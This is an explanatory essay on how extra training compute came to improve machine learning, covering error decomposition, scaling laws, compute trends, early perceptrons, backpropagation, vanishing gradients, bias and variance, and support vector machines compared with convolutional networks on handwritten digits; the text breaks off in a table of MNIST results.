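# How Extra Compute Came to Improve Machine Learning, and What Could Change That

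## What it means for extra compute to help

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn rules from examples. The field dates from the 1950s, and for much of its history researchers could expect little improvement from giving a learning method ten times more computation. Between about 2006 and 2020, more computation began to produce steady improvement, and by the end of that period researchers could forecast how much improvement a given amount would produce. A small example will introduce most of the concepts needed to understand this change.

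Suppose an electricity company wants to use records of past days to predict a city's daily demand from the day's temperature. Demand is high on cold days, when people heat their homes, and on hot days, when they cool them, so a graph of demand against temperature is roughly U-shaped. A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the number of parameters is the model's size. A straight line has two, a height and a slope. A small neural network, which combines many simple units into a formula that can fit curves, might have a hundred.

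Training means setting the parameters from the records. The computer starts with arbitrary values, predicts the demand for some past day, measures the error, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this for every day on record, often going through the full set hundreds of times. The loss is a number that summarizes the errors, and lower is better. The loss that matters in the end is the one on days left out of training (the test loss, or test error), because a flexible formula can match old records very closely just by fitting their chance variation.

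Training a simple neural network takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter each time it processes an example, two for the prediction and four for the correction. With a hundred parameters, a thousand days and five hundred passes, that comes to 300 million operations. This total is the training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications. A phone can do 300 million of them in well under a second. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3.1 × 10^23, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models.

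The company could also train its model on 10 days of records, then on 100, then on 1,000, and plot the test error each time. This plot, called the learning curve, usually drops steeply at first and then more and more slowly. The company can use it to see how much additional records would help. How much additional compute would help depends on where the remaining error comes from.

### Where the error comes from

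Some error no model can remove. Two days with the same temperature will differ in demand because of a football match or a factory holiday, and a model that sees only the temperature has no way of knowing. This is the irreducible loss. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007), split everything above it into three parts:

excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

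Approximation error arises when the model family cannot represent the true relationship. A straight line cannot follow a U-shaped curve, so even the best line will miss badly at one or both ends of the temperature range. Estimation error comes from having too few examples. If the company has ten days of records, all from May, the curve that best fits those days will not be the curve that best fits the year. Optimisation error is the gap between the best available fit to the records and the fit the computer had reached when training stopped.

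Reducing one part of the error often increases another part or the training time. A richer family of formulas lowers the approximation error, but it raises the estimation error, because a flexible formula has more ways to fit accidental patterns, and it takes longer to train. More examples lower the estimation error but also lengthen training. Stopping early saves time but leaves some optimisation error. Bottou and Bousquet treated the problem as minimising the total error under two limits, one on the number of examples and one on computing time. The problem is compute-limited if time runs out first and data-limited if the examples run out first. In the data-limited case, the company can keep improving its fit to the examples it has, but it won't learn what happens in January.

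When compute is the limit, the best way to train may be an imprecise one. The two authors compared four training procedures and found that the ones that correct the parameters after every example, known as stochastic gradient descent, predicted new cases best even though they fit the training examples worst. Each step takes the same amount of compute however many training examples there are, so the time saved by fitting less precisely can be used to process more of them. Their proof covers only simple models with one best setting of the parameters, which excludes neural networks, though modern networks are trained with descendants of the same procedure.

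Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, restate the split for modern networks as three bottlenecks: capacity, coverage of the data, and optimisation. In their analysis, the largest bottleneck roughly determines the reducible part of the loss. If that is right, relieving either of the others barely lowers the loss.

### Four ways to waste compute

The split distinguishes three ways extra compute can be wasted. First, the model may already fit as well as its form allows. A straight line can't become a curve, even after a million passes through the data. Second, training may fail at larger size. A network with more units could represent the U and much else, but the procedure that worked for a small network may never find good settings for the big one, so optimisation error cancels any gain from the extra capacity. Third, there may be too little data, in which case a larger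 model only fits the same ten days in May more exactly.

These cases are hard to tell apart, because in each one a larger run leaves the test error unchanged or makes it worse. But each needs a different remedy (a richer model family, a better training procedure, or more data), and applying one may only reveal the next obstacle.

The remaining way to waste compute is less obvious because the method does improve, but the compute it needs grows faster than the benefit. Suppose a method's error falls with the square root of the number of examples, so that halving the error takes four times as many examples. If compute rises in proportion to the number of examples, halving the error takes four times as much compute. If compute rises with the cube of the number of examples, halving the error takes 64 times as much, even though the learning curve is the same.

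### How fast the loss falls

When a method avoids the ceiling and compute really is the limit, a simple formula often describes the result:

L = E + A · C^(−a)

Here L is the test loss, C the training compute and E the irreducible loss. The second term is the reducible loss. A sets its starting level, and a, the scaling exponent, sets how fast it falls as compute grows. The formula assumes a good split of compute between model size and training examples. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) fitted curves of this form to several kinds of data. The exponents for compute ranged from 0.048 for language to 0.19 for tiny images.

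The difference between those exponents greatly changes how much compute is needed. To halve the reducible loss, compute has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/a), which is about ten (2^3.33) when a = 0.3 and about a million (2^20) when a = 0.05. The table shows the reducible loss, starting from 1, for both power laws and for a hypothetical method with a ceiling, whose reducible loss can never go below 0.7.

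| Compute multiplied by | Power law, a = 0.3 | Power law, a = 0.05 | Curve that flattens at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The method with a ceiling is ahead of the slow power law at ten and at a hundred times the compute, and falls behind only at around three hundred times. A researcher who could test only up to a hundred times the compute would have had good evidence for choosing the wrong method.

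Zou and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why the loss follows a power law instead of dropping quickly and stopping. They treat a task as an endless collection of separate patterns, a few of them common and most of them rare, where the k-th most common appears with a frequency proportional to k^(−α). Training picks up the common patterns first. More data, capacity or training time allows rarer ones to be learned, and the loss that remains is the combined frequency of all the patterns not yet learned. There is always another pattern to learn, so improvement never quite stops, but each new one comes up less often than the last. In this model, ten times the data removes a little over half of the reducible loss when α is 1.5, but only about a fifth when α is 1.1, because rare patterns then make up much more of the whole. The result depends on strong assumptions, including that patterns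 are independent and that training learns them in order of frequency, so it is better taken as an intuition than as an account of what happens inside real networks.

### Helping, helping predictably, and being worth the price

Extra compute helps if it lowers the test loss. It helps predictably if someone can fit a curve to the losses of a few small runs and use it to forecast the loss of a large run before starting it. Extra compute can also help unpredictably, for instance if large networks sometimes train well and sometimes fail for no clear reason. An accurate forecast can still be discouraging, since the flattening curve in the table is as predictable as the ones next to it.

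Extra compute can improve a model without being worth its price, and a small exponent makes it look like a poor purchase. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) examines the exponent of 0.05 for language models and calls the result "poor but predictable scaling". With no constant term in that fit, halving the loss takes a millionfold increase in compute. In most of computer science, a compute requirement that rises with the 20th power of the desired accuracy would be a reason to look for another approach. According to the essay, companies went ahead because they had a great deal of room to spend more and because the benefits might be enormous. There was indeed room to grow, as Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from February 2025, took about 110,000 times the compute of its GPT-2, from February 2019.

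Also, nobody wants a low loss for its own sake. Henighan and colleagues took models trained to generate images and trained them further to classify photographs. Classification kept improving with model size even where the loss on generating images had almost levelled off. So the last small reductions in loss may have considerable practical value, and the exponent alone isn't enough to judge whether a larger run is worthwhile.

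### What developers spent

No single record shows the returns to compute over seventy years, because tasks and measures of success kept changing. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) does record the compute itself, for 123 milestone systems published from 1952 onwards. To qualify, a system generally had to learn from data, come with experimental results, advance the state of the art and be notable in some way, such as by having more than 1,000 citations. The selection of recent systems was more subjective.

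Where a paper did not report its training compute, the team either counted the operations that the model's design implied or worked back from the hardware and the training time. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a companion summary, describes the guesses behind the second method. The team often assumed that chips ran at a tenth of their full speed, and often inferred the type of chip from the year. It expected most estimates to be right to within a factor of about two, which matters little when the systems' training compute spans some twenty powers of ten. The figures cover only the final training run, not the trial runs before it.

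Straight lines fitted to the logarithm of compute gave a doubling time of about 20 months before 2010 (uncertainty range 17 to 29 months) and about 6 months afterwards (4 to 9 months). This difference is the solid part of the finding, because the ranges are far apart and starting the second period in 2012 instead of 2010 barely changes the result.

The evidence for the third era is weaker. Sevilla and colleagues saw a separate line of large-scale systems, paid for by big companies, that began in late 2015 with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The compute used for these systems doubled about every 10 months. Sevilla and colleagues picked them out by eye and then chose a statistical threshold to match. They put the jump at 10 to 100 times the compute of ordinary systems in their abstract but at 100 to 1,000 times in their conclusion, and they said they were not confident in the distinction.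 When Epoch AI returned to the question in 2024 with about three times as many estimates, it instead tracked the ten largest models at any time. By that definition, and with two outlying AlphaGo versions left out, frontier compute grew more slowly after about 2018, at roughly 4 times a year.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The cost of training has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. At that pace of compute growth, a millionfold increase takes a little under nine years. At the pace before 2010, it would have taken 33 years, most of a career, and a method with an exponent of 0.05 would have looked much like one that had stopped improving.

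All of these figures measure what developers spent, which is only indirect evidence of what they gained. The trend before 2010 roughly matches Moore's law, the doubling of transistor density about every two years. Researchers may have used whatever newer machines gave them and seen little reason to pay for more, or they may have had good uses for more compute but no money for it. After 2010, spending could overstate or understate the gains. Companies may overspend on a prestige project. Sevilla and colleagues cite a rough estimate of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, a later version of the Go program, and note how much media attention it drew. Companies may also underspend for years. Epoch AI tentatively explains the slowdown around 2018 by suggesting that experiments had until then been small for the available hardware, so developers could grow them quickly once they saw that larger runs were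 worthwhile. There are several competing explanations for why budgets grew, but on this one, the gains from compute were available for some time before developers paid for them.

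## Early neural networks, 1957 to 1995: why larger ones did not work better

A larger budget would have done little for the first neural networks, because their design severely limited what they could learn. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, conceived the perceptron in 1957 as a simplified model of how nerve cells recognise patterns. He then built one, the Mark I Perceptron, with US military funding. According to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, its 400-pixel camera sent signals through a layer of 512 adjustable weights to eight outputs.

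A weight is a parameter that multiplies an input. With two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, a perceptron computes

s = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b

and outputs 1 if s is above zero and 0 otherwise. The offset b sets how much evidence a 1 requires. Rosenblatt's training rule leaves the weights alone when the output is right. After a mistake it changes each one:

new w = old w + (target − output) · x

The offset changes by (target − output). If the perceptron outputs 0 when the target is 1, the offset and the weights on all active inputs go up by one, which moves the perceptron closer to outputting 1 the next time it receives the same inputs.

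The perceptron convergence theorem states that if any setting of the weights classifies every example correctly, this rule will reach such a setting after a finite number of corrections. For the proof, the offset counts as one more weight, on an input that is always 1, and all the weights start at zero. Let u be a correct set of weights, scaled to length 1, let γ be the smallest margin by which u gets an example right, and let R be the length of the longest input. Each correction increases the overlap between the current weights and u by at least γ, and increases the squared length of the weights by at most R², because corrections happen only when the current weights misclassify an example. After k corrections, the overlap is at least kγ and the length is at most R√k. The overlap can't exceed the length, so k is at most (R/γ)².

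The theorem promises nothing if no correct setting exists. The standard example is exclusive or (XOR), where the answer is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is on. A perceptron that computes it would have to satisfy four conditions:

- both inputs off: b ≤ 0
- only the first on: w1 + b > 0
- only the second on: w2 + b > 0
- both on: w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0, but adding the first and last gives w1 + w2 + 2b ≤ 0, so the four conditions can't all hold.

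Further training therefore repeats the same corrections. Suppose the weights start at zero and the four cases come in the order listed, with the case where only the second input is 1 before the case where only the first is. At the end of the second pass, w1 = −1, w2 = 0 and b = 1. On the third pass the perceptron gets every case wrong, makes four corrections and ends with the same three values. Every later pass repeats the third, so training beyond the second pass brings no improvement.

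### What Minsky and Papert proved, and what they guessed

Rosenblatt's perceptrons partly avoided this problem by using a layer of fixed feature detectors between the image and the weights. The detectors were often wired at random, and each responded to a pattern among a few image points. With a detector for "both inputs on", a perceptron can easily compute XOR. The question was then how many detectors a harder task would need, and how much of the image each would have to cover.

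Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two mathematicians working on artificial intelligence at MIT, analysed tasks such as telling whether a drawn figure is all in one piece in *Perceptrons* (1969). Suppose each detector covers only a small patch of the picture, and a long figure is in two pieces. Redrawing either its left or right end joins the pieces, but redrawing both leaves it in two pieces again, which is the same pattern as XOR. No detector covers both ends, so their effects on the total add up. If redrawing the left end pushes the total over the threshold, and redrawing the right end does too, then redrawing both pushes it further still, and the perceptron wrongly answers "connected".

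Larger detectors avoid the contradiction but soon become impractical. Minsky and Papert showed that on an image of 100 by 100 points, the detectors for this task must each read many hundreds of points. There are so many possible detectors of that size that a modest random sample is unlikely to include the right ones. They also found that for some tasks the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, or the training time, grows faster than exponentially with the number of image points. They therefore thought the convergence theorem was almost uninformative. A machine with finitely many settings could also find a correct one by trying them all, so the important question was how much faster training was than exhaustive search.

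They also described the results of experiments with such machines by perhaps a hundred groups. The machines performed well on very simple problems, but their performance fell off rapidly on harder ones, and the situation "isn't usually improved much by increasing the size and running time". They gave no measurements with this remark, but it is an early description of a method that gained little from more compute.

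None of these proofs covered networks that train their own detectors. For those, the book contains an "intuitive judgment" that the extension to many layers would be sterile, and a call for others to confirm or reject it. The same passage notes that if every unit in a network without loops reads a limited number of others, the whole network can still compute only predicates of limited order, which combine evidence from a limited number of image points at a time. But that limit can grow quickly with depth. If each unit reads ten units in the layer below, four layers can cover all 10,000 points of a 100-by-100 image.

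*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) documents that many researchers understood both the XOR limit and the greater power of multilayer networks well before 1969. The engineer Bernard Widrow told Olazaran that the proofs were "pretty much irrelevant" to the more complicated networks his own group was working on. Olazaran argues that the book helped end the dispute through its authors' standing and allies as much as through its mathematics. That may well explain why funding and interest moved elsewhere. But researchers also lacked an adequate way to train the inner layers, and extra layers were of little use until they had one.

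### How backpropagation works

The missing method became widely known in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams described backpropagation in *Nature*. Others had found it earlier, including Paul Werbos in a 1974 thesis. Backpropagation works out how much each unit in a network contributed to an error. This is difficult for hidden units, which lie between the input and the output, because a training example includes the correct output but not the right values for those units.

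The hard threshold must be replaced first, because a small change in a weight usually leaves a thresholded output unchanged, so you can't tell whether to raise or lower the weight. The usual replacement was the sigmoid, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Training on one example then works as follows.

1. Going forwards, each unit adds up its weighted inputs to get s and outputs σ(s).
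2. At the output unit, the computer takes the difference between the output and the target and multiplies it by the slope of the sigmoid at s. The result is that unit's error signal.
3. Going backwards, the error signal of each hidden unit is the sum of the error signals of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight, with the total then multiplied by the hidden unit's own slope.
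4. Each weight changes in proportion to the error signal of the unit it leads to, times the output of the unit it comes from, in the direction that reduces the error.

As an example, take a chain of one input, one hidden unit and one output, with an input of 1, both weights at 0.5, no offsets and a target of 1. The hidden unit outputs 0.62 and the output unit 0.58, which is 0.42 too low. The sigmoid's slope at the output is 0.24, so the output's error signal is −0.42 times 0.24, or −0.10. The hidden unit's error signal is that number times the weight, 0.5, and the hidden unit's own slope, also about 0.24, which gives −0.012. Multiplied by the step size, the increase is 0.064 for the second weight but only 0.012 for the first.

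One backward pass computes the corrections for every weight and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Without it, a researcher could change each weight separately and measure the error, but a network with a million weights would need a million forward passes for each round of corrections. Backpropagation thus let researchers get past the limits of single-layer networks with far less computation, so larger and deeper networks should have followed.

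### Why depth defeated it

In the small example, the error signal shrank to about an eighth of its size in one step. Each layer multiplies the signal by the slope of the sigmoid, σ(s)·(1 − σ(s)), which is at most 0.25, when σ(s) is 0.5. Ignoring the weights, ten layers therefore multiply the signal by at most 0.25^10, or about one millionth.

The weights could in principle make up for this, but small starting weights make it worse. In a network with layers of 100 units and starting weights drawn evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, a typical weight has a size of about 0.058. A unit receives 100 error signals with mixed signs, which partly cancel, so their sum is about 10 times (the square root of 100) the size of a single one. Each layer then multiplies the signal by roughly 10 × 0.058 × 0.25, or 0.14.

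| Layers crossed | Largest factor from the slopes alone | Typical factor with small starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.00006 |
| 10 | 0.000001 | 0.000000004 |

A weight of 4 would exactly cancel a slope of 0.25, but a weight that large also tends to push the next unit towards the flat parts of the sigmoid. At s = 4, the slope is only 0.018. If the weights are large and the slopes stay high, the signal can grow with every layer, making the corrections far too big.

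This is the vanishing gradient problem (the gradient is the full list of corrections). The layers nearest the input stay close to their random starting values, and the last layers have to learn from what those layers pass on. Training for longer helps little when the first layer changes a million times more slowly than the last. Making the steps a million times larger would speed up the first layer, but the last layer's steps would then be far too large for it to learn. So a deeper network could easily end up worse than a shallow one, even though it was able to represent more.

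Sepp Hochreiter analysed the problem for recurrent networks in his 1991 diploma thesis in Munich. These networks process a sequence one step at a time, feeding their state from each step into the next. Over 20 steps, a recurrent network is equivalent to a 20-layer network whose layers all have the same weights. Hochreiter found that error signals tend to shrink or grow exponentially as they pass back through the steps.

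A test with a single neuron showed how little it took for training to fail. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, used sequences from two classes, in which only the first few values identified the class and everything after them was random noise. At the end, the neuron had to output 0.8 for one class and −0.8 for the other, so it had to remember one bit. Its state followed the formula

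x(t) = tanh(w · x(t−1) + h(t))

where h(t) is the input and tanh is a function like the sigmoid that runs from −1 to 1. If w is above 1, the neuron has two stable states, one positive and one negative, and small amounts of noise can't flip it from one to the other. A solution therefore exists. The team even made the task easier by letting the training procedure set the informative inputs directly.

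They trained the neuron on 20-step sequences with three informative values, 18 times for each combination of noise level and starting weight. Training rarely succeeded when the noise was strong or the starting weight was small. When they lengthened the sequences, it became extremely hard to train the neuron successfully.

To protect a stored bit from noise, a network has to damp small disturbances. The gradient measures how much a small change at the start would alter the output at the end, so damping disturbances also shrinks the gradient. Bengio and colleagues proved that in a network that stores information this way, the gradient from early steps goes to zero as the sequence gets longer. Their explanation does not depend on the sigmoid's low slope, so it also applies to tanh, whose slope can reach 1. A network that did not damp disturbances could pass the gradient back, but noise would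 soon erase what it had stored. A follow-up paper, *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies*, attributes the difficulty to a long product of derivatives, one for each time step, the same kind of product as in the table.

Extra compute could help if it went into a different method. The team also tried simulated annealing, which makes random changes to the weights and needs no gradient. It performed well on all three test problems but took about ten times as much training as the other methods. The largest network in these tests had only 25 weights, and random search usually gets much harder as the number of weights grows. A version of gradient descent that took larger steps in flat directions beat the ordinary one, though it too got worse as the sequences lengthened. The team said that recurrent networks could still be trained. Starting with short sequences, for example,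 often put the weights in the right region for longer ones.

### The statistical case for small networks

Even researchers who stayed with one hidden layer, where the gradient has only a short way to travel, had a reason to keep it small. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, set it out. Imagine training the same network many times, each time on a fresh sample of examples, and asking all the trained copies for a prediction on the same new case. Their average prediction may be off, and the individual predictions will scatter around that average. Averaged over the samples, the squared error above the irreducible part is exactly

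(average prediction − true mean)² + average of (prediction − average prediction)²

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. They correspond roughly to Bottou and Bousquet's approximation error and estimation error, and they trade off in the same way. As the network grows, bias should fall and variance rise, and their sum should trace a U. Past the bottom of the U, enlarging the network without adding data makes its predictions worse.

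The three first tested this by training networks to tell which side of a wavy line a point was on. Each training set had 100 points, and they trained 100 networks of each size. The largest network, with 15 hidden units, did best when the line separated the classes cleanly. They also added noise by blurring the boundary, so that some points near it fell in the wrong class. As the noise increased, the best network became smaller, down to a single hidden unit.

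They also used 1,200 handwritten digits, made harder to recognize by flipping a fifth of the pixels at random, and trained each network on 200 of them. A network with four hidden units and about a thousand weights predicted new digits best after about 100 passes through the training data. Further training improved its fit to the training digits but made its predictions worse, so the extra compute was harmful.

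The digit experiment is weaker evidence about network size than its place in the argument suggests. Bias fell and variance rose as hidden units were added, broadly as expected, but Geman and colleagues admitted that the effects were "not perfectly demonstrated", because variance dipped again in the largest networks. They attributed this to training that had not fully converged and to stopping it at the best moment. Their largest network, with 24 hidden units, had about 6,400 weights for its 200 training images, and a simple reading of the theory would predict a very bad result. Researchers returned to such cases decades later, under the name double descent.

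Still, they firmly concluded that a flexible learner would need a prohibitively large training set for hard problems in vision or speech, and that parallel machines and fast hardware "do not help" with this. If they were right, the field was limited by data, and faster computers would not solve the problem. Common practice fitted this view. *The Effective Number of Parameters*, from the same period, describes the search for a network design as usually starting with small networks and then considering larger ones. Someone who searches in that order and stops when the test error first rises will never see how even larger networks perform.

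The U-shaped curve also applies to a fixed amount of data. Geman and colleagues noted that if a network grows at a suitable pace as its training set grows, both bias and variance can go to zero. The best size therefore increases with the amount of data. They doubted that anyone could collect enough examples for hard problems, and experiments with 200 digits could not settle that question. They proposed building the right assumptions into the network so that it would need fewer examples.

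### The exception: networks that read digits

In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs built a convolutional network to recognize handwritten digits from postal codes. A small stroke or corner looks much the same wherever it appears in an image, so a detector useful in one place is likely to be useful everywhere. Each unit in the first hidden layer takes input from only a 5 by 5 patch of pixels, and a whole grid of units spread over the image shares the same 25 weights. The second hidden layer does the same with the output of the first. The third hidden layer and the output layer are fully connected.

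These shared weights allowed the network to be deep without having too many parameters to estimate from the available data. It had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 separate parameters, and LeCun's group trained it on 7,291 digits. It misread about 5 per cent of the test digits. Without sharing, the group would have had to estimate nearly seven times as many parameters from the same data. Sharing greatly reduces variance and adds little bias, because the assumption behind it is close to true for images.

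Sharing weights reduces the number of parameters but not the arithmetic, because the computer still has to process every connection. Each shared weight is therefore used in many more operations per image than an ordinary weight. This allows a convolutional network to use more compute on each example without needing a matching increase in data, which was rare among the methods of the time.

Sharing weights does not prevent the vanishing gradient, however. The problem was worst in recurrent networks, which also share weights, across time steps. The digit network had just three hidden layers, and LeCun's group used a steeper function than the sigmoid and scaled each unit's starting weights to its number of inputs. With those choices, the error signal could pass back through so few layers without vanishing. The approach also worked outside the laboratory, and in 1996 NCR built Bell Labs' digit-recognition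 technology into its commercial cheque-reading machines, according to Communications of the ACM.

### Hinton's explanation, looking back

By the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers had given up on backpropagation, many of them for support vector machines, which were easier to use and had a better theory. In a lecture for his 2012 online course on neural networks, Hinton said the popular explanation for this, that backpropagation couldn't make good use of several layers, was largely wrong. He gave three other reasons: computers were thousands of times too slow, labelled datasets were hundreds of times too small, and researchers had started deep networks with weights that were too small, so the gradients shrank to almost nothing.

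Slow computers limited the period's one clear success more than they caused its failures. No computer could have trained a single-layer perceptron to compute XOR, and Geman's digit networks got worse with more training. But LeCun's group had a method that worked, and their network took about three days to train on a workstation. A run a thousand times larger would have taken about eight years on the same machine. Compute was therefore a real limit once the other obstacles were gone, and Hinton's figure of "thousands of times" is plausible for problems harder than recognizing digits.

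The shortage of data is a better-supported explanation. Hinton agrees with Geman and colleagues that large networks needed far more examples than anyone had, though they disagree about whether this was a lasting limit on learning or a result of how little data was available in 1992. Hinton thought the answer depended on the task. With a few noisy measurements and little structure to find, the main danger is mistaking noise for structure, so a small model or a support vector machine makes sense. Images and speech have a great deal of structure and relatively little noise, and there he expected large networks to work well when given large datasets. The wavy-line experiment fits his view of noisy tasks, since blurring the boundary favoured the smallest network. Nothing from the period tests his view of images and speech at scale.

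Neither slow computers nor a shortage of data can explain the results of the one-neuron experiment. Bengio and colleagues could generate as many examples as they wanted with a random-number generator, and training a single neuron takes very little computation. Hinton's third reason, poor starting weights, explains more, because the starting weight made a large difference to whether training succeeded. But the theorem holds for any starting weights. Once a recurrent network of this kind stores a bit securely, its gradient fades. Poor starting weights are a more convincing explanation for ordinary deep networks, where the table shows how much of the loss they could cause.

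Hinton concluded that the limitation had been practical, not theoretical. For multilayer networks, this is right if "practical" includes not knowing how to set their initial weights and train them, a problem that faster machines and bigger datasets would not have solved by themselves. The popular explanation that backpropagation could not exploit many layers is also partly right, because it usually failed to do so with the methods people used.

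He ended the lecture by describing a 1995 bet that both sides lost. Larry Jackel, who headed the adaptive systems research group at Bell Labs, bet that by 2000 people would understand in theory why big networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large datasets. Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines, bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks.

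## Kernel methods, 1992 to 2010: exact solutions at a cost that grew too fast

When Vapnik made his bet, he and his colleagues at Bell Labs already had a rival to neural networks, the support vector machine (SVM). Guyon describes its origin in *Data Mining History*. Her husband, Bernhard Boser, spent his last three months at Bell Labs before they moved to Berkeley programming an algorithm that Vapnik had invented in the 1960s. At first it could draw only straight boundaries between classes. Vapnik suggested adding products of the inputs, and Guyon proposed a shortcut that became known as the kernel trick. Vapnik resisted because the trick came from a competing team at his old institute in Russia, but Boser tried it anyway and it worked.

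### How a support vector machine works

Like a perceptron, an SVM adds up weighted features and picks one of two classes according to the sign of the total. If a boundary can separate the training examples at all, usually infinitely many can, and Rosenblatt's rule stops at whichever one it reaches first. An SVM instead finds the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest example. Let y be +1 or −1 depending on the class of example x, and let Φ(x) be the list of its features. Training then means solving

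minimise ½‖w‖², subject to y · (w · Φ(x) + b) ≥ 1 for every training example

The margin is 1/‖w‖, so the smallest weights that meet the conditions give the widest margin. In noisy data, some examples lie on the wrong side of any sensible boundary. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) therefore extended the method to allow violations, with a constant C that sets how heavily each one counts.

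The kernel trick makes very long feature lists affordable. Both the training problem and the finished classifier use the features only through dot products between pairs of examples, so a function K that gives the dot product directly can replace the features altogether. The classifier becomes

output = sign of [ Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b ]

where the sum runs over the training examples and training sets one number αᵢ for each. For instance, K(x, z) = (1 + x · z)² corresponds to a list that includes the product of every pair of inputs. With two inputs this list contains the "both inputs on" detector, so an SVM with this kernel has no trouble with XOR. Raising the bracket to the fourth power brings in all products of up to four inputs. For an image of 784 pixels there are about 16 billion of these, but the kernel needs fewer than 800 multiplications to compare two images. Another common choice,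 the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − z‖²), is close to 1 for near-identical examples and close to 0 for very different ones. Its feature list is infinitely long, and it can represent any continuous boundary.

The training problem is also convex, so it has no local minima where a solver could get stuck short of the best solution, and any sound solver reaches the same answer. Campbell (2000) listed this among the method's attractions, along with its few adjustable settings and the lack of any need to find a network design by experiment. The guarantee later turned out to matter less than it seemed. LeCun told Communications of the ACM that bad local minima proved relatively rare in neural networks, and that larger networks were easier to optimise. But in the 1990s, a method that gave repeatable results without much expertise was a welcome change.

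### Why more computation added so little

Once an SVM solver has found the best boundary for a given kernel, C and set of examples, further computation on them changes nothing. In practice, further steps stop being useful even earlier. Bottou and Lin point out in *Support Vector Machine Solvers* that optimisation error can fall exponentially with the number of steps, while the approximation and estimation errors fall at best somewhere between 1/√n and 1/n, where n is the number of examples. Optimisation error therefore soon becomes negligible next to the other two. A researcher with a computer ten times faster would mostly get the same classifier sooner. She could also try more values of C and γ, but with only two numbers to tune, further searching soon brings little improvement.

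Further gains required more examples, which steeply increased the memory and compute needed. The kernel compares examples in pairs, so the kernel matrix, which holds all the comparisons among n examples, has n² entries. The table below gives the matrix's size at eight bytes per entry and shows how training compute grows from a base of 10,000 examples if it rises with the square or the cube of n.

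| Training examples | Full kernel matrix | Compute, if it grows as n² | Compute, if it grows as n³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.8 GB | 1 | 1 |
| 60,000 | 29 GB | 36 | 216 |
| 1,000,000 | 8 TB | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Good solvers never compute the whole matrix. An example that lies well clear of the boundary on the correct side has αᵢ = 0 and drops out of the sum. The remaining examples are the support vectors that give the method its name. Bottou and Lin report that efficient solvers compute little beyond the comparisons that involve at least one support vector, so the amount of computation depends on how many support vectors there are. Checking a solution means comparing all n examples with all S support vectors, which takes about n·S operations. If R support vectors lie right on the margin, finding their exact weights means solving a system of equations, which takes about R³ operations.

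Both computations would be manageable if S stayed small as n grew, but *Sparseness of Support Vector Machines* (Steinwart, 2003) proved that it usually does not. For the standard SVM with a Gaussian kernel, the share of training examples that become support vectors tends towards twice the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. Bottou and Lin's intuitive explanation is that every misclassified training example is a support vector, and the solution needs about as many correctly classified support vectors to balance them. If even the best possible classifier would get 5 per cent of cases wrong, about 10 per cent of the training examples become support vectors. With a million training examples, each new prediction then takes about 100,000 comparisons, one for each support vector.

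Versions with a least-squares loss do worse, because nearly every example becomes a support vector. Noise-free data can be an exception. Steinwart showed that in one variant the number of support vectors then grows more slowly than the number of examples, but he added that completely noise-free problems are rare in practice. The general result holds in the limit of large samples and under technical conditions, though Bottou and Lin found that the compute used by real solvers grew at close to the predicted rate, between n² and n³.

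If error falls as 1/√n, halving it takes 16 to 64 times the compute. This corresponds to a scaling exponent between 0.17 and 0.25, much better than the 0.05 for language models. Comparing pairs made SVMs compute-intensive, but that alone would not have made extra compute a poor way to reduce error. Whether it was depended on how fast error actually fell with more data.

### The digit tests at Bell Labs

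The clearest head-to-head comparison of SVMs and convolutional networks comes from handwritten digits. Vapnik, Cortes and Guyon, from the SVM camp, wrote *Learning Algorithms For Classification* (Le Cun, Jackel and colleagues, 1995) with the builders of the convolutional networks. The SVM misread 1.1 per cent of the test digits. Law (2011) notes in *A Simple Introduction to Support Vector Machines* that this equalled LeNet-4, a carefully designed convolutional network, and that the result did much to make SVMs popular.

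LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) extended the comparison in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, using the 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits now known as MNIST. Some methods were also trained on slightly distorted copies of the digits.

| Classifier | Trained on distorted copies | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 | no | 1.1% |
| SVM, fourth-degree polynomial kernel | no | 1.1% |
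| LeNet-5 | no | 0.95% |
| LeNet-5 | yes | 0.8% |
| SVM, ninth-degree polynomial kernel | yes | 0.8% |
| Three LeNet-4 networks combined | yes | 0.7% |

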